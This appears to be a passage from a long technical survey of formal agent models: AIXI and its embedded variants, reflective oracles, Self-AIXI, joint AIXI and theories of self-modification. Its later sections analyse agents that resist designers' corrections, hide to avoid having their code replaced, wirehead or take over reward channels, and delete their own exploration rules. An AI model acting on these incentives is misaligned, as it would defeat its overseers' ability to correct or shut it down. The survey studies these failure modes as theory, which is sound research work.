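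The theorem does not establish how quickly the agent will learn to avoid anvils. For that, Wyeth relies on engineers performing the surgery before they give the agent powerful equipment, and on the agent generalising from small changes to being crushed. He also assumes a very good approximation of AIXI. A weaker one might mistake its own poor choices for interference, because they differ from the choices it arrives at when it recalculates.

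These defences answer the claim that AIXI will destroy itself, at least for an agent with careful teachers. They do not let AIXI represent its own computation. Wyeth's agent learns that surgery interferes with its choices, but it never considers that its circuits produce those choices.

### Naturalized induction

Bensinger uses the term "naturalized induction" for the search for a form of learning without this limitation, one that would let a reasoner treat its own computation as a physical process in the world it is learning about. He attributes three of AIXI's faults to the lack of this ability: its predictions assume it will run forever, its goals concern only its own inputs, and it cannot plan to improve itself.

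To introduce the problem, he describes a program that sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow fields and predicts the next one. An ordinary predictor looks for a pattern in the colours. A naturalized predictor could also consider that each colour is a state of its own circuits, and that breaking those circuits would end the sequence.

Bensinger proposed that such a reasoner use bridge hypotheses, which link a description of the physical world to the reasoner's own experiences. For the colour predictor, one such hypothesis might be that it sees yellow whenever a particular circuit carries a current. A commenter on his AIXI post asked how this would change an agent's behaviour, since the link doesn't identify either end as the agent itself. This is a serious difficulty, because AIXI's hypotheses must already specify which camera produces the images they predict, and AIXI can't learn from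 that what happens to its choices when the box breaks.

Another commenter thought that basing utility on the world model instead of the inputs, as in Hibbard's proposal, would remove the difficulty because the agent could then find itself in the model. A third replied that he would not know where to begin writing a program that could do this. Even if the agent found the box that represents it in the model, it would still have to connect the box's output to its own decision. A complete physical model of the box would already predict which action the box will take, while the agent is still comparing that action with the alternatives.

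## Models that place the planner inside its world

AIXI cannot represent its own computation because it is harder to compute than every environment it considers. A program can approach any probability in those environments from below, with estimates that never fall. The weighted mixture of all the environments also has this property, so AIXI's predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, but its rule for choosing an action does not. If the estimates so far put action L at 0.50 and action R at 0.48, either may still rise, so no program can determine at that point which will end up higher.

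A Bayesian predictor eventually becomes accurate if it gives the true world some weight from the start, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI loses this guarantee in a world that contains a second AIXI, because its hypotheses do not include such worlds.

Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses does not solve the problem, because it changes AIXI's beliefs, which may change its best policy, and the new policy may also be missing from the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply to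 any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. If the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on it. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither finishes. A device that determines whether ordinary programs halt would not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

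Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question: is the probability that machine *M* returns 1 greater than *p*? The machine may itself consult the oracle. For machines that always finish, the oracle's answers must satisfy

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

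This exception prevents a version of the liar paradox. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with a probability above one-half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the machine always does the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with a probability of exactly one-half, and the rule permits a random answer at that value.

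An agent can use the oracle to make decisions in a world that contains its own program. In one example, the world pays $20 if the agent chooses action 0 and $15 if it chooses action 1. The agent builds a machine *E* that flips a biased coin, with

$$P(E = 1) = \frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}$$

Here *W*(*a*) is the amount the agent would receive if it output *a*, and *u* is its utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If output 0 earns $20, with a utility of 1, and output 1 earns $15, with a utility of 0.75, the coin comes up 1 with probability 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one-half and outputs the answer. The oracle answers 0, so the agent receives $20.

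The same method works if the world contains other agents, because they are more machines that the oracle can answer questions about. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this idea to build reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle. This agent is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can assign weight to worlds that contain agents like itself.

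No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one ever more closely. At stage *k*, the program uses a table of answers to the first *k* questions, each rounded to a multiple of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. At stage 3, for instance, the table contains three probabilities in eighths. The program runs the machines in those questions for *k* steps and checks that the table fits what they have done so far. It then looks for a longer, finer table that extends this one. Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one chain of tables can continue forever, and the search converges to an oracle. Nobody can tell at any stage how close the table is to its final values. The result also implies that a reflective oracle cannot determine for every program whether it halts, because its random answers provide too little information.

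Wyeth and Hutter suggest that researchers may have undervalued reflective AIXI. They point out that it has a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI, whose exact best action may not even be limit-computable. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes reflective oracles as a very general solution to self-reference, because they let agents reason about each other as they would about anything else in the world. It adds that the resulting models of rational agents still have major limitations.

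Leike and colleagues point out that even with a grain of truth, an agent may behave badly because it explores too little to correct a false belief. Agents that use Thompson sampling draw a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act for a while as if it were true. They explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium, but it may be a bad one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two such agents may end up defecting forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is also an equilibrium.

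Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply that solution.

### An agent that is uncertain about its own policy

Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has beliefs about its environment, like AIXI, and also about which policy it is following. It compares the actions available now but does not search for the best plan after that. Instead, it predicts how it will behave later:

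$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h, a)$$

Here ξ is the agent's mixture of possible environments, ζ is its mixture of possible policies, and *Q* is the total discounted reward it expects if it takes action *a* after history *h* and then behaves as ζ predicts. The agent's own improvements become part of its history, so it can learn to expect further improvements.

Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that its mixture of policies gives enough weight to the policy the agent follows. They did not prove this for any particular mixture, but Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* both use reflective oracles to construct a mixture that satisfies the assumption.

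Even then, wrong beliefs about its later choices can lead the agent to settle for a smaller reward. In a simplified example, the agent can take a reward of 0.3 now and stop, or go on to a second step where a green button gives a reward of 1 and a red button gives 0. AIXI assumes it will press green, so it goes on. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 20% chance of pressing green, it values going on at 0.2 and takes the 0.3. It would have pressed green, but it never finds that out because it never reaches the buttons.

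Catt and colleagues conjectured that failures of this general kind require exotic sets of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a counterexample using a prior that favours short programs, as AIXI's does. The counterexample relies on measuring program length with a universal machine picked to suit it, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

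Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct design they call joint AIXI, in which a single universal distribution covers the whole history of actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this design would fail, but few had analysed it.

In joint AIXI, an action changes the weights of the hypotheses. Hypothesis *i* starts with weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and gives probability ν<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*, *a*) to history *h* followed by action *a*. Its weight when the agent considers that action is

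$$w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In the first, the agent picks L nine times out of ten, and its reward is 1 whatever it does. In the second, it picks R nine times out of ten, and its reward is 0 whatever it does. Conditioning on L raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R. Joint AIXI therefore picks L, although its action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

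Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, so L and R would both have a value of 0.5. A defender of the causal view could change the example by adding a bonus of 0.2 for choosing R in either world. Joint AIXI would still choose L, and would be 0.2 worse off than if it had chosen R, whichever hypothesis was true.

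Wyeth and Hutter prove theorems about how well joint AIXI predicts its percepts. The usual guarantees do not apply, because the policy that chooses its actions is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. So they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their main negative result, Theorem 7, uses about the simplest world possible, with no observations, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern after a few rounds. Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the whole record of rewards shrinks to zero. This can happen even if the distribution gives the correct reward a high probability in every round. If that probability were 0.9 in every hundredth round and 1 in all the others, the probability of the whole record after 10,000 rounds would be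 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000, and would keep falling.

AIXI's ordinary mixture does not have this problem. If the copying world has a weight of one in a million, the mixture always gives the record at least that probability. Theorem 8 follows because the joint distribution's probability falls to zero while the mixture's does not, so no constant factor can make up for the difference. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the joint distribution also has an unlimited advantage on some other histories.

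Some of the damage occurs because the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to less than 1, so Wyeth and Hutter also consider a normalised predictor, which scales them up to sum to 1. Theorem 10 concerns sequences in which a computable rule fixes the digits at certain positions, and a program can recognise those positions. The probability that the normalised predictor assigns to the correct digits there approaches 1, even if an adversary picks all the others. Theorem 11 applies this to agents. It shows that joint AIXI with normalised predictions learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, provided the interaction never ends. The result probably does not extend to random environments, though that question is open.

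Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would produce the bad sequence of actions itself. The sequence cannot be computable, but joint AIXI's policy isn't computable either, so the policy might produce it. But the agent's own choices may be regular enough for it to learn normally. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

They also mention another way to combine the hypotheses, in which the designer turns each one into an environment before mixing them and lets percepts, but not actions, change the weights. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every record of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it learns the copying world.

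### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, combines joint prediction with a self-referential oracle. Each hypothesis is a universe, a program that outputs the agent's actions and percepts as a single sequence. The agent's predictor ρ is a weighted mixture of these universes. A universe may contain other agents that also use ρ, so its program needs access to ρ's predictions, even though ρ is itself a mixture of such programs.

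An oracle avoids this circularity by answering whether ρ gives the next digit a probability greater than *p*. As with a reflective oracle, it may answer at random if that probability equals *p*. The researchers prove that at least one consistent predictor exists and call it a reflective universal inductor. It can predict agents that use it to predict others, without simulating an endless chain of guesses. The researchers do not know whether each prior has only one such predictor.

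The reflective universal inductor leaves out missing probability, whereas a reflective oracle may distribute it among the possible outputs in any way. The tradeoff is that all agents using the inductor must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action. The query limit rules out planning over an unlimited horizon, so these agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on ρ to predict their own later behaviour.

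The researchers' main claim is that such agents can cooperate when they think the other player is likely enough to choose as they do. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent plays against what may be a copy of itself, and believes with probability *s* that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2*s*, and defecting has an expected value of *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*, so the agent cooperates if *s* is above three-quarters. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's will defect, because defecting gains it 1 whatever the other player does.

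A simplicity prior favors universes with shorter descriptions, which gives an agent some reason to expect other agents to be similar to it. If two agents have separate programs of 500 bits each, describing both takes about 1,000 bits. If one is a copy of the other, it takes 500 bits and a short instruction to use the program twice. The researchers prove that a prior of this kind always links some policies with some environments, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. The proof does not show that two real AI systems would judge each other similar enough to cooperate.

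Their convergence results are also weaker than the word "rational" suggests. If the agents assign some probability to the universe they are in, each eventually plays a near-best reply to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about actions it never takes. The researchers prove that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs make it look best, much as the dogmatic prior does for AIXI. Here the agent may treat merely departing from its habits as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

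All the agents must also share one oracle, whose answers already determine what each should expect of the others. Real systems have no such oracle, and the researchers expect any practical approximation to lose the grain of truth. They draw a parallel with language models, which can also predict both actions and observations. But training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps on batches of data and does not perform this exact Bayesian calculation. How much of the theory holds under such approximations is unknown.

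### Planning for damage to one's own choices

An agent can include its own algorithm among its hypotheses and still drop the anvil. Suppose an agent has learned from smaller knocks that a hard blow makes its circuits choose at random, and its history records whatever the circuits output. In each cycle, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An undamaged agent always picks the rewarded action, while a damaged one averages 0.5 per cycle. Pulling a lever gives a bonus of 5 and drops the anvil, with 100 cycles still to go afterward.

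Leaving the lever alone is worth 100. An agent that predicts its own later behaviour values pulling the lever at 5 + 50 = 55, so it leaves the lever alone. An agent that takes the maximum over every later action assumes it will still choose correctly, so it values pulling the lever at 105 and pulls it. Joint AIXI plans this way, even if its hypotheses describe the damage accurately. The version of embedded AIXI that uses a reflective oracle and plans without a limit does too, because its formula replaces the predicted actions with whichever actions would earn the most.

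| Model | Can its hypotheses include its own algorithm? | What it assumes about its choices after the blow |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | It will choose the best action |
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | It will choose the best action |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes | It will act as its beliefs about its policy predict |
| Joint AIXI | No | It will choose the best action |
| Embedded AIXI, unlimited planning | Yes | It will choose the best action |
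| Embedded AIXI, planning *k* steps | Yes, if it approximates the calculation where necessary | Best actions for *k* steps, then predicted ones |

The agents that rely on self-prediction come closest to solving the anvil problem, but they are less protected when they plan over more steps. If the agent chooses freely for *k* steps, including the step in which it pulls the lever, it values the lever at 54.5 + 0.5*k*, so it pulls the lever once *k* exceeds 91. For agents that use the reflective universal inductor, the proof that they approach a best reply to their beliefs requires *k* to keep growing. An agent built to meet that condition would plan as if it were undamaged over longer and longer periods.

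Events that destroy the agent raise a further difficulty. Martin and colleagues interpreted AIXI's missing probability as its chance of death. Reflective oracles and normalisation both reassign that probability to ordinary percepts, so an agent using either would need explicit hypotheses about death. The reflective universal inductor keeps the missing probability, and the researchers suggest reading it as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. Even unlimited planning can leave out part of this probability. If a universe has a 10% chance of stopping before the agent's next action, a planner that evaluates only what would follow each action never counts that 10%.

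Beliefs that link the agent to its world can let it learn about itself by watching other computers. In a universe program, one rule can cover all the computers, including the agent's, so the agent could learn from seeing others break that an anvil would disrupt its own choices. Whether it learns this depends on the lengths of the competing programs, and it benefits only if its planning uses those predictions. Self-AIXI lacks this advantage because its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment, so watching other computers break does not directly change its beliefs about its own policy.

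Orseau and Ring's 2012 work on space-time embedded intelligence went furthest in removing the boundary between agent and world. Wyeth and Hutter describe that work as a series of models that place the agent progressively deeper in the universe's computation. In the most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. A falling anvil needs no special treatment in this model, because it can overwrite those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The model represents the anvil problem correctly, but a designer would need further assumptions to work out how such an agent could learn to avoid the anvil.

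## Planners that can change themselves

When a planner's program is part of the world, the planner's actions may change that program. Karnofsky's tool seems to avoid this because it only prints plans. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build an oracle more intelligent than themselves without letting it improve itself. If they managed it, they would not have to solve the problems of self-modification, and he would worry less about recruiting people experienced in the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves. But he wrote that this "eliminates only one dimension of the work", because the oracle would still need a model of the world, a search for plans and a way to explain them. It is also hard to keep a planner from modifying itself.

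### Asking an oracle for a better oracle

Suppose engineers ask their oracle how to build the most accurate oracle possible with the hardware they own. It prints a program, they run it, and they ask the new oracle the same question. After ten rounds, the engineers are running a program they did not write, with nine others between it and the design they understood, even though none of these programs changed its own code.

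Karnofsky's safeguards for the first oracle were to fix the data and the list of actions in advance. But an oracle that gathers its own data will usually predict better, so a search for the most accurate design will tend to drop the restriction on data unless the engineers ask for it to be kept. They can add "keep the data fixed" to their request, but a design could meet this requirement and still prompt its users to type in whatever would improve its predictions. To preserve the purpose of a safeguard, the oracle needs information about that purpose, just as an agent would.

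The engineers could read each new program before running it. They could also ask the present oracle what the new one would do, and reject any design whose predicted behaviour they disliked. Or they could stop asking for new designs, since Google Maps is useful even though it cannot design a better version of itself. These are sensible precautions, but reading the code works best when the program is short. A long program is another plan that nobody can check. If a design's score depends partly on whether the engineers will adopt it, a design with a well-hidden fault ranks above one with the same fault in plain view, even if the search has no motive to deceive them. As with the misleading medical report, this can happen only if the prediction function accounts for the engineers' reaction.

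### Two ways to self-modify

An agent with a robot arm or a network connection may be able to install the new program without engineers. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would still keep its goals, because it is more likely to reach a goal if its later versions also pursue that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They wanted agents with no incentive to change themselves for the worse, since they doubted that designers could stop a highly intelligent agent from finding a way to make such changes.

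In AIXI's model, an action affects only the world. In theirs, each action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = (\check a_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

The first part, *ǎ*<sub>*t*</sub>, is an ordinary action, such as a chess move. In policy modification, the second part names the policy that will choose the next action. In utility modification, it names the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is best for that function. An agent stays unchanged by naming the policy or utility function it already has.

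The agent cannot choose from every conceivable policy. A policy must specify what to do after every possible history, including which policy to use next, so there are always more policies than names for them. If the names are computer programs, the agent can switch to any policy that a program can carry out.

This definition covers a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. It does not cover ordinary learning. A program that plays better after a thousand games may have followed a single policy throughout, one that specified from the start how to respond to those games.

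The two kinds of modification have nearly the same effects. Any policy is the best one for a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, so an agent that can choose its utility function can change its behaviour in any way. They differ mainly when the agent also uses the new function to score its plans.

### Who acts in the future, and who scores it

Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, which are rules for scoring an action by its expected consequences. At step *t*, with γ as the discount factor, they are

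$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\,\pi_{t+2},\ldots}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is the history of ordinary actions and percepts through step *k*. E is the expected value, and its subscript gives the policies that choose the later actions. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step, while ignorant and realistic agents score every step with the function they have now. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a new policy will take over once it installs one; the other two formulas assume that the present policy, π, will keep choosing.

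The researchers describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward in its latest percept. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function return 1 for everything.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. An agent that plays as well as it can averages a reward of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. Once its utility is 1 whatever happens, it has no reason to choose good moves, and its reward averages only 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. In the model, the agent can change its utility function and make a move in the same step, so that step still earns 0.6. The plan to change the utility function is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 by the original utility function.

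| Agent | Score for leaving itself alone | Score for setting its utility to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its utility function |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves itself alone |

If any of the agents types in the command, its chess performance falls from 6 to 1.5. The agents differ only in what they predict and how they score it.

### Hedonistic agents

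Theorem 14 generalises the first row of the table. A policy that sets utility to 1 at every step has the highest possible hedonistic value, 1/(1 − γ). An equivalent result holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its own changes of policy, so the theorem does not depend on a mistake about who will act later.

Everitt and colleagues warn that designers can build this fault into a reinforcement learner by having it maximise whatever utility it will assign at each step. The standard agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds maximised its utility this way by setting the value of both objects to +1.

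They leave open what such an agent does next. At worst, it becomes a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its own code intact so that it can keep collecting its utility. They compare it to a computer virus, a very simple survival agent that can already be hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being switched off. The outcome seems to depend on how the agent scores shutdown. It has a strong incentive to prevent shutdown if being off counts as a utility of 0 forever, as death did for Martin and colleagues' reward maximiser, but none if its utility function returns 1 even for a history in which it is off.

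### Ignorant agents

According to Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step have the same ignorant value. The chess agent may leave itself alone, install a program that plays at random or damage its own circuits, and its value function rates all three equally.

Any small advantage can break the tie, so the agent may damage itself even though it has no reason to seek the damage. Suppose one move is worth 0.01 more than the next best, but the text of that move crashes the program that chooses later moves. The ignorant agent types it in and gains 0.01. A realistic agent would also count the games it would lose after the crash.

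The anvil problem has the same source. Everitt and colleagues note that designers who assume an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant one. Removing that assumption from the agent's model of the world is not enough, because an agent can model its own workings accurately and still plan ignorantly. The planner that pulled the lever for a bonus of 5 made this mistake. It knew that a blow would scramble its circuits but assumed it would still choose the best action afterwards.

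The fault is hard to train away with rewards. Bensinger considered using incremental rewards to teach AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, to modify itself. AIXItl could learn that a change to its code brings a reward, but it could not represent how the change would affect its later actions.

### Realistic agents

Theorem 16 shows that if an agent's first policy is the best by the realistic value function, every policy it later switches to will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen.

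The proof works one step at a time. Suppose an optimal agent considers a successor that would make one bad choice, only after one particular percept. The theorem assumes that the agent gives every possible percept a probability above zero. If this percept has a probability of one in a thousand and the bad choice loses 2 units of utility, installing the successor lowers the expected total by 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018. Keeping the present policy scores slightly higher, so the agent does not install the successor. Any successor it does install must also choose optimally, so the same argument applies to that successor's own changes.

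In 2012, Hibbard proved that at least one best policy never modifies itself. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it also holds for the ignorant agent. Theorem 16 covers every best policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties between them.

It still allows useful changes, such as a rewrite that chooses the same moves in half the time. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification in the utility function. Such a penalty would be difficult to write because it would have to exempt useful changes and cover all others. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices could produce, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for a position that its play will never reach.

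Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the expected value of the original utility function, which is exactly what realistic agents maximise. The result is useful for its comparison with other agents, which shows that Omohundro's argument fails if an agent does not predict what its modifications will do, or if it uses a future utility function to score the outcome.

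### What Theorem 16 leaves out

The realistic chess agent does not rewrite its utility function, but it can still take over its reward channel. Its utility is the reward it receives, so if it can alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 at every step, its current utility function gives that plan a score of 10. To prevent this, designers need a utility function that does not simply repeat the reward signal, as in the repairs by Hibbard and by Everitt and Hutter.

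Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed proposals for protecting the reward and utility functions of AI systems. He found that many people expected a rational machine to choose not to wirehead, but concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity. Theorem 16 supports the expectation for an agent's utility function, but not for its reward signal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's percepts do not depend on how it modifies itself. This assumption fails whenever something in the world can read the agent's code, as Omega can in the Precommitment Game.

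A third assumption is that the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues call removing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent would have to learn the effects of changing its code. Learning by trial is risky because a change can destroy the agent. In a comment on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, the reader who expected a rewired AIXItl to overwrite itself saw the same problem for every agent that starts without detailed information about its environment.

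### Why a realistic agent resists correction

An agent that protects its utility function will also protect a mistaken one. Suppose the chess agent's designers meant to reward wins but wrote a utility function that counts captured pieces. The agent earns 0.6 per step by that function, for a discounted total of 6. If the designers correct the function after this step, the agent will play to win and capture fewer pieces, which the mistaken function scores at 0.3 per step. The agent therefore values being corrected at 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, which is 2.7 less than it expects if left alone, so it will give up any amount of utility below 2.7 to stop its designers.

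An ignorant agent gives the future a score of 6 with or without the correction, so it has no reason to resist. The diamond collector that ignored corrections when planning was indifferent in the same way. But an indifferent agent can also damage itself. A designer would like an agent to be indifferent to corrections by people but careful about everything else that could change its program. Neither the ignorant nor the realistic value function distinguishes between the two.

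Everitt and colleagues describe two further changes that a realistic agent may make to itself. First, if its designers have it learn their values by repeatedly replacing its utility function, the agent has an incentive to stop the learning, because each replacement would turn it towards a goal it does not yet have. Second, the agent may stop itself from exploring. Suppose its program picks a random action one time in twenty so that it can discover mistakes in its model of the world. The agent expects these random actions to be worse than the ones it currently believes are best, so it may delete the rule and leave the mistakes uncorrected.

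### When the world can rewrite the agent

Theorem 16 covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Ring and Orseau also let the world change the agent in the second half of their paper on the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The agent's code is stored in the world, where other things can read and overwrite it, but an infinitely fast device outside the world runs it. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the code the agent proposes to run next. The world returns an observation and the code that will actually run.

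They compare a reward seeker in this world with a survival agent, which they define by its utility function:

$$u_t = 1 \ \text{ if } c_t = c_0, \qquad u_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> is the agent's original code and *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is its code at step *t*. According to Statement 6, the best reward seeker and the best survival agent behave identically under three conditions. First, both already know how their world works. Second, the world can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. Third, the agent can still observe the world's true signals while it falsifies its reward.

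The best reward seeker sets its reward to 1 at every step while the original code is running, and its reward is 0 once the simpleton is running. The survival agent also scores 1 exactly when the original code is running. Since both agents score the same and look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and can either stay in its laboratory or hide. If it stays, there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody permanently replaces its code. Hiding reduces the chance to 0.1%. A survival agent expects about 63 steps with its code intact if it stays and about 95 if it hides, so it hides. A reward seeker with a delusion box also hides, because it expects the same numbers as total reward. A reward seeker without a box earns 0.5 per step for work in the laboratory and nothing elsewhere. It expects a total reward of about 31 if it stays and 0 if it hides,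 so it stays and works. The delusion box removes this reason to stay because it lets the agent supply its own reward.

Ring and Orseau infer that real reward seekers can behave "precisely like survival agents" under reasonable circumstances. This conclusion depends on their special case more than they acknowledge, because the only alternative to the original code in that case is a program that earns nothing. If the world could also install a simple program that sets the reward to 1 forever, the reward seeker would not resist the replacement, but the survival agent would. A reward seeker protects its own code only when losing that code would interrupt the reward. People who wanted to switch off either agent would face much the same resistance.

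The other agents in their paper fare differently:

- **Goal seeker:** It cannot watch for danger while it fakes success, so it may first look for a safe state, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, by eliminating threats or by negotiating.
- **Prediction seeker:** It faces a similar conflict, because looking at the world helps it survive but exposes it to data that it may predict badly.
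- **Knowledge seeker:** It also protects its code, since it must stay intelligent to learn. But Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that it does not become a pure survival agent, because an intact program that sits in a safe place learns nothing.

Even a pure survival agent may protect itself badly. Statement 5 describes a world where one action deletes the agent's program for a step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns enough probability to this world, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

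### The offer to become a simpleton

The simpleton first appears in a companion paper, Orseau and Ring (2011), *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, where the world can read the agent's code but cannot change it. The paper uses the "Simpleton Gambit" to examine whether different agents would choose to modify themselves to their own detriment. The gambit offers the agent an extremely high reward, more than it could get in any other way, if it turns itself into a program that can no longer choose its actions. AlexMennen, in the wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, concludes that a utility maximiser would accept. An agent that wrongly believes the offer gives up its ability to act and gets very little for it.

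Suppose a reward seeker has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step from honest work. It is offered 1 per step to turn itself into a simpleton, which will earn nothing if the offer is false. If *p* is the probability that the offer is genuine, the agent accepts when 1,000*p* > 500, so it must be more than 50% sure.

An agent that plans ignorantly is much easier to fool because it assumes that if the offer is false, it will lose one step's reward and then go back to work. It therefore accepts once *p* exceeds about 0.1%, but after it accepts, no agent capable of going back to work remains.

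Accepting a genuine offer is rational by the standard of expected reward, because intelligence is useful to a reward seeker only as a way of getting reward, and in this world the agent gets more reward by becoming stupid. Omohundro's argument gives an agent reason to preserve its goals, but not its abilities.

### Changes that require a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2007, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. It can start as an ordinary program with a search for proofs attached. For example, if it can prove that a faster planning method will earn more utility, it installs that method.

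Such a proof concerns only the utility function in the machine's axioms. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine would still use a delusion box if its utility were the reward it received. A proof that setting the reward to 1 raises its expected reward would be correct, and the machine would act on it.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a similar agent inside a world model based on Orseau and Ring's. The agent approves a change to itself only if it can prove that the change is safe in a specific sense. They expect an advanced AI to modify itself regularly but usually leave most of its design intact, so the agent must be able to justify small changes.

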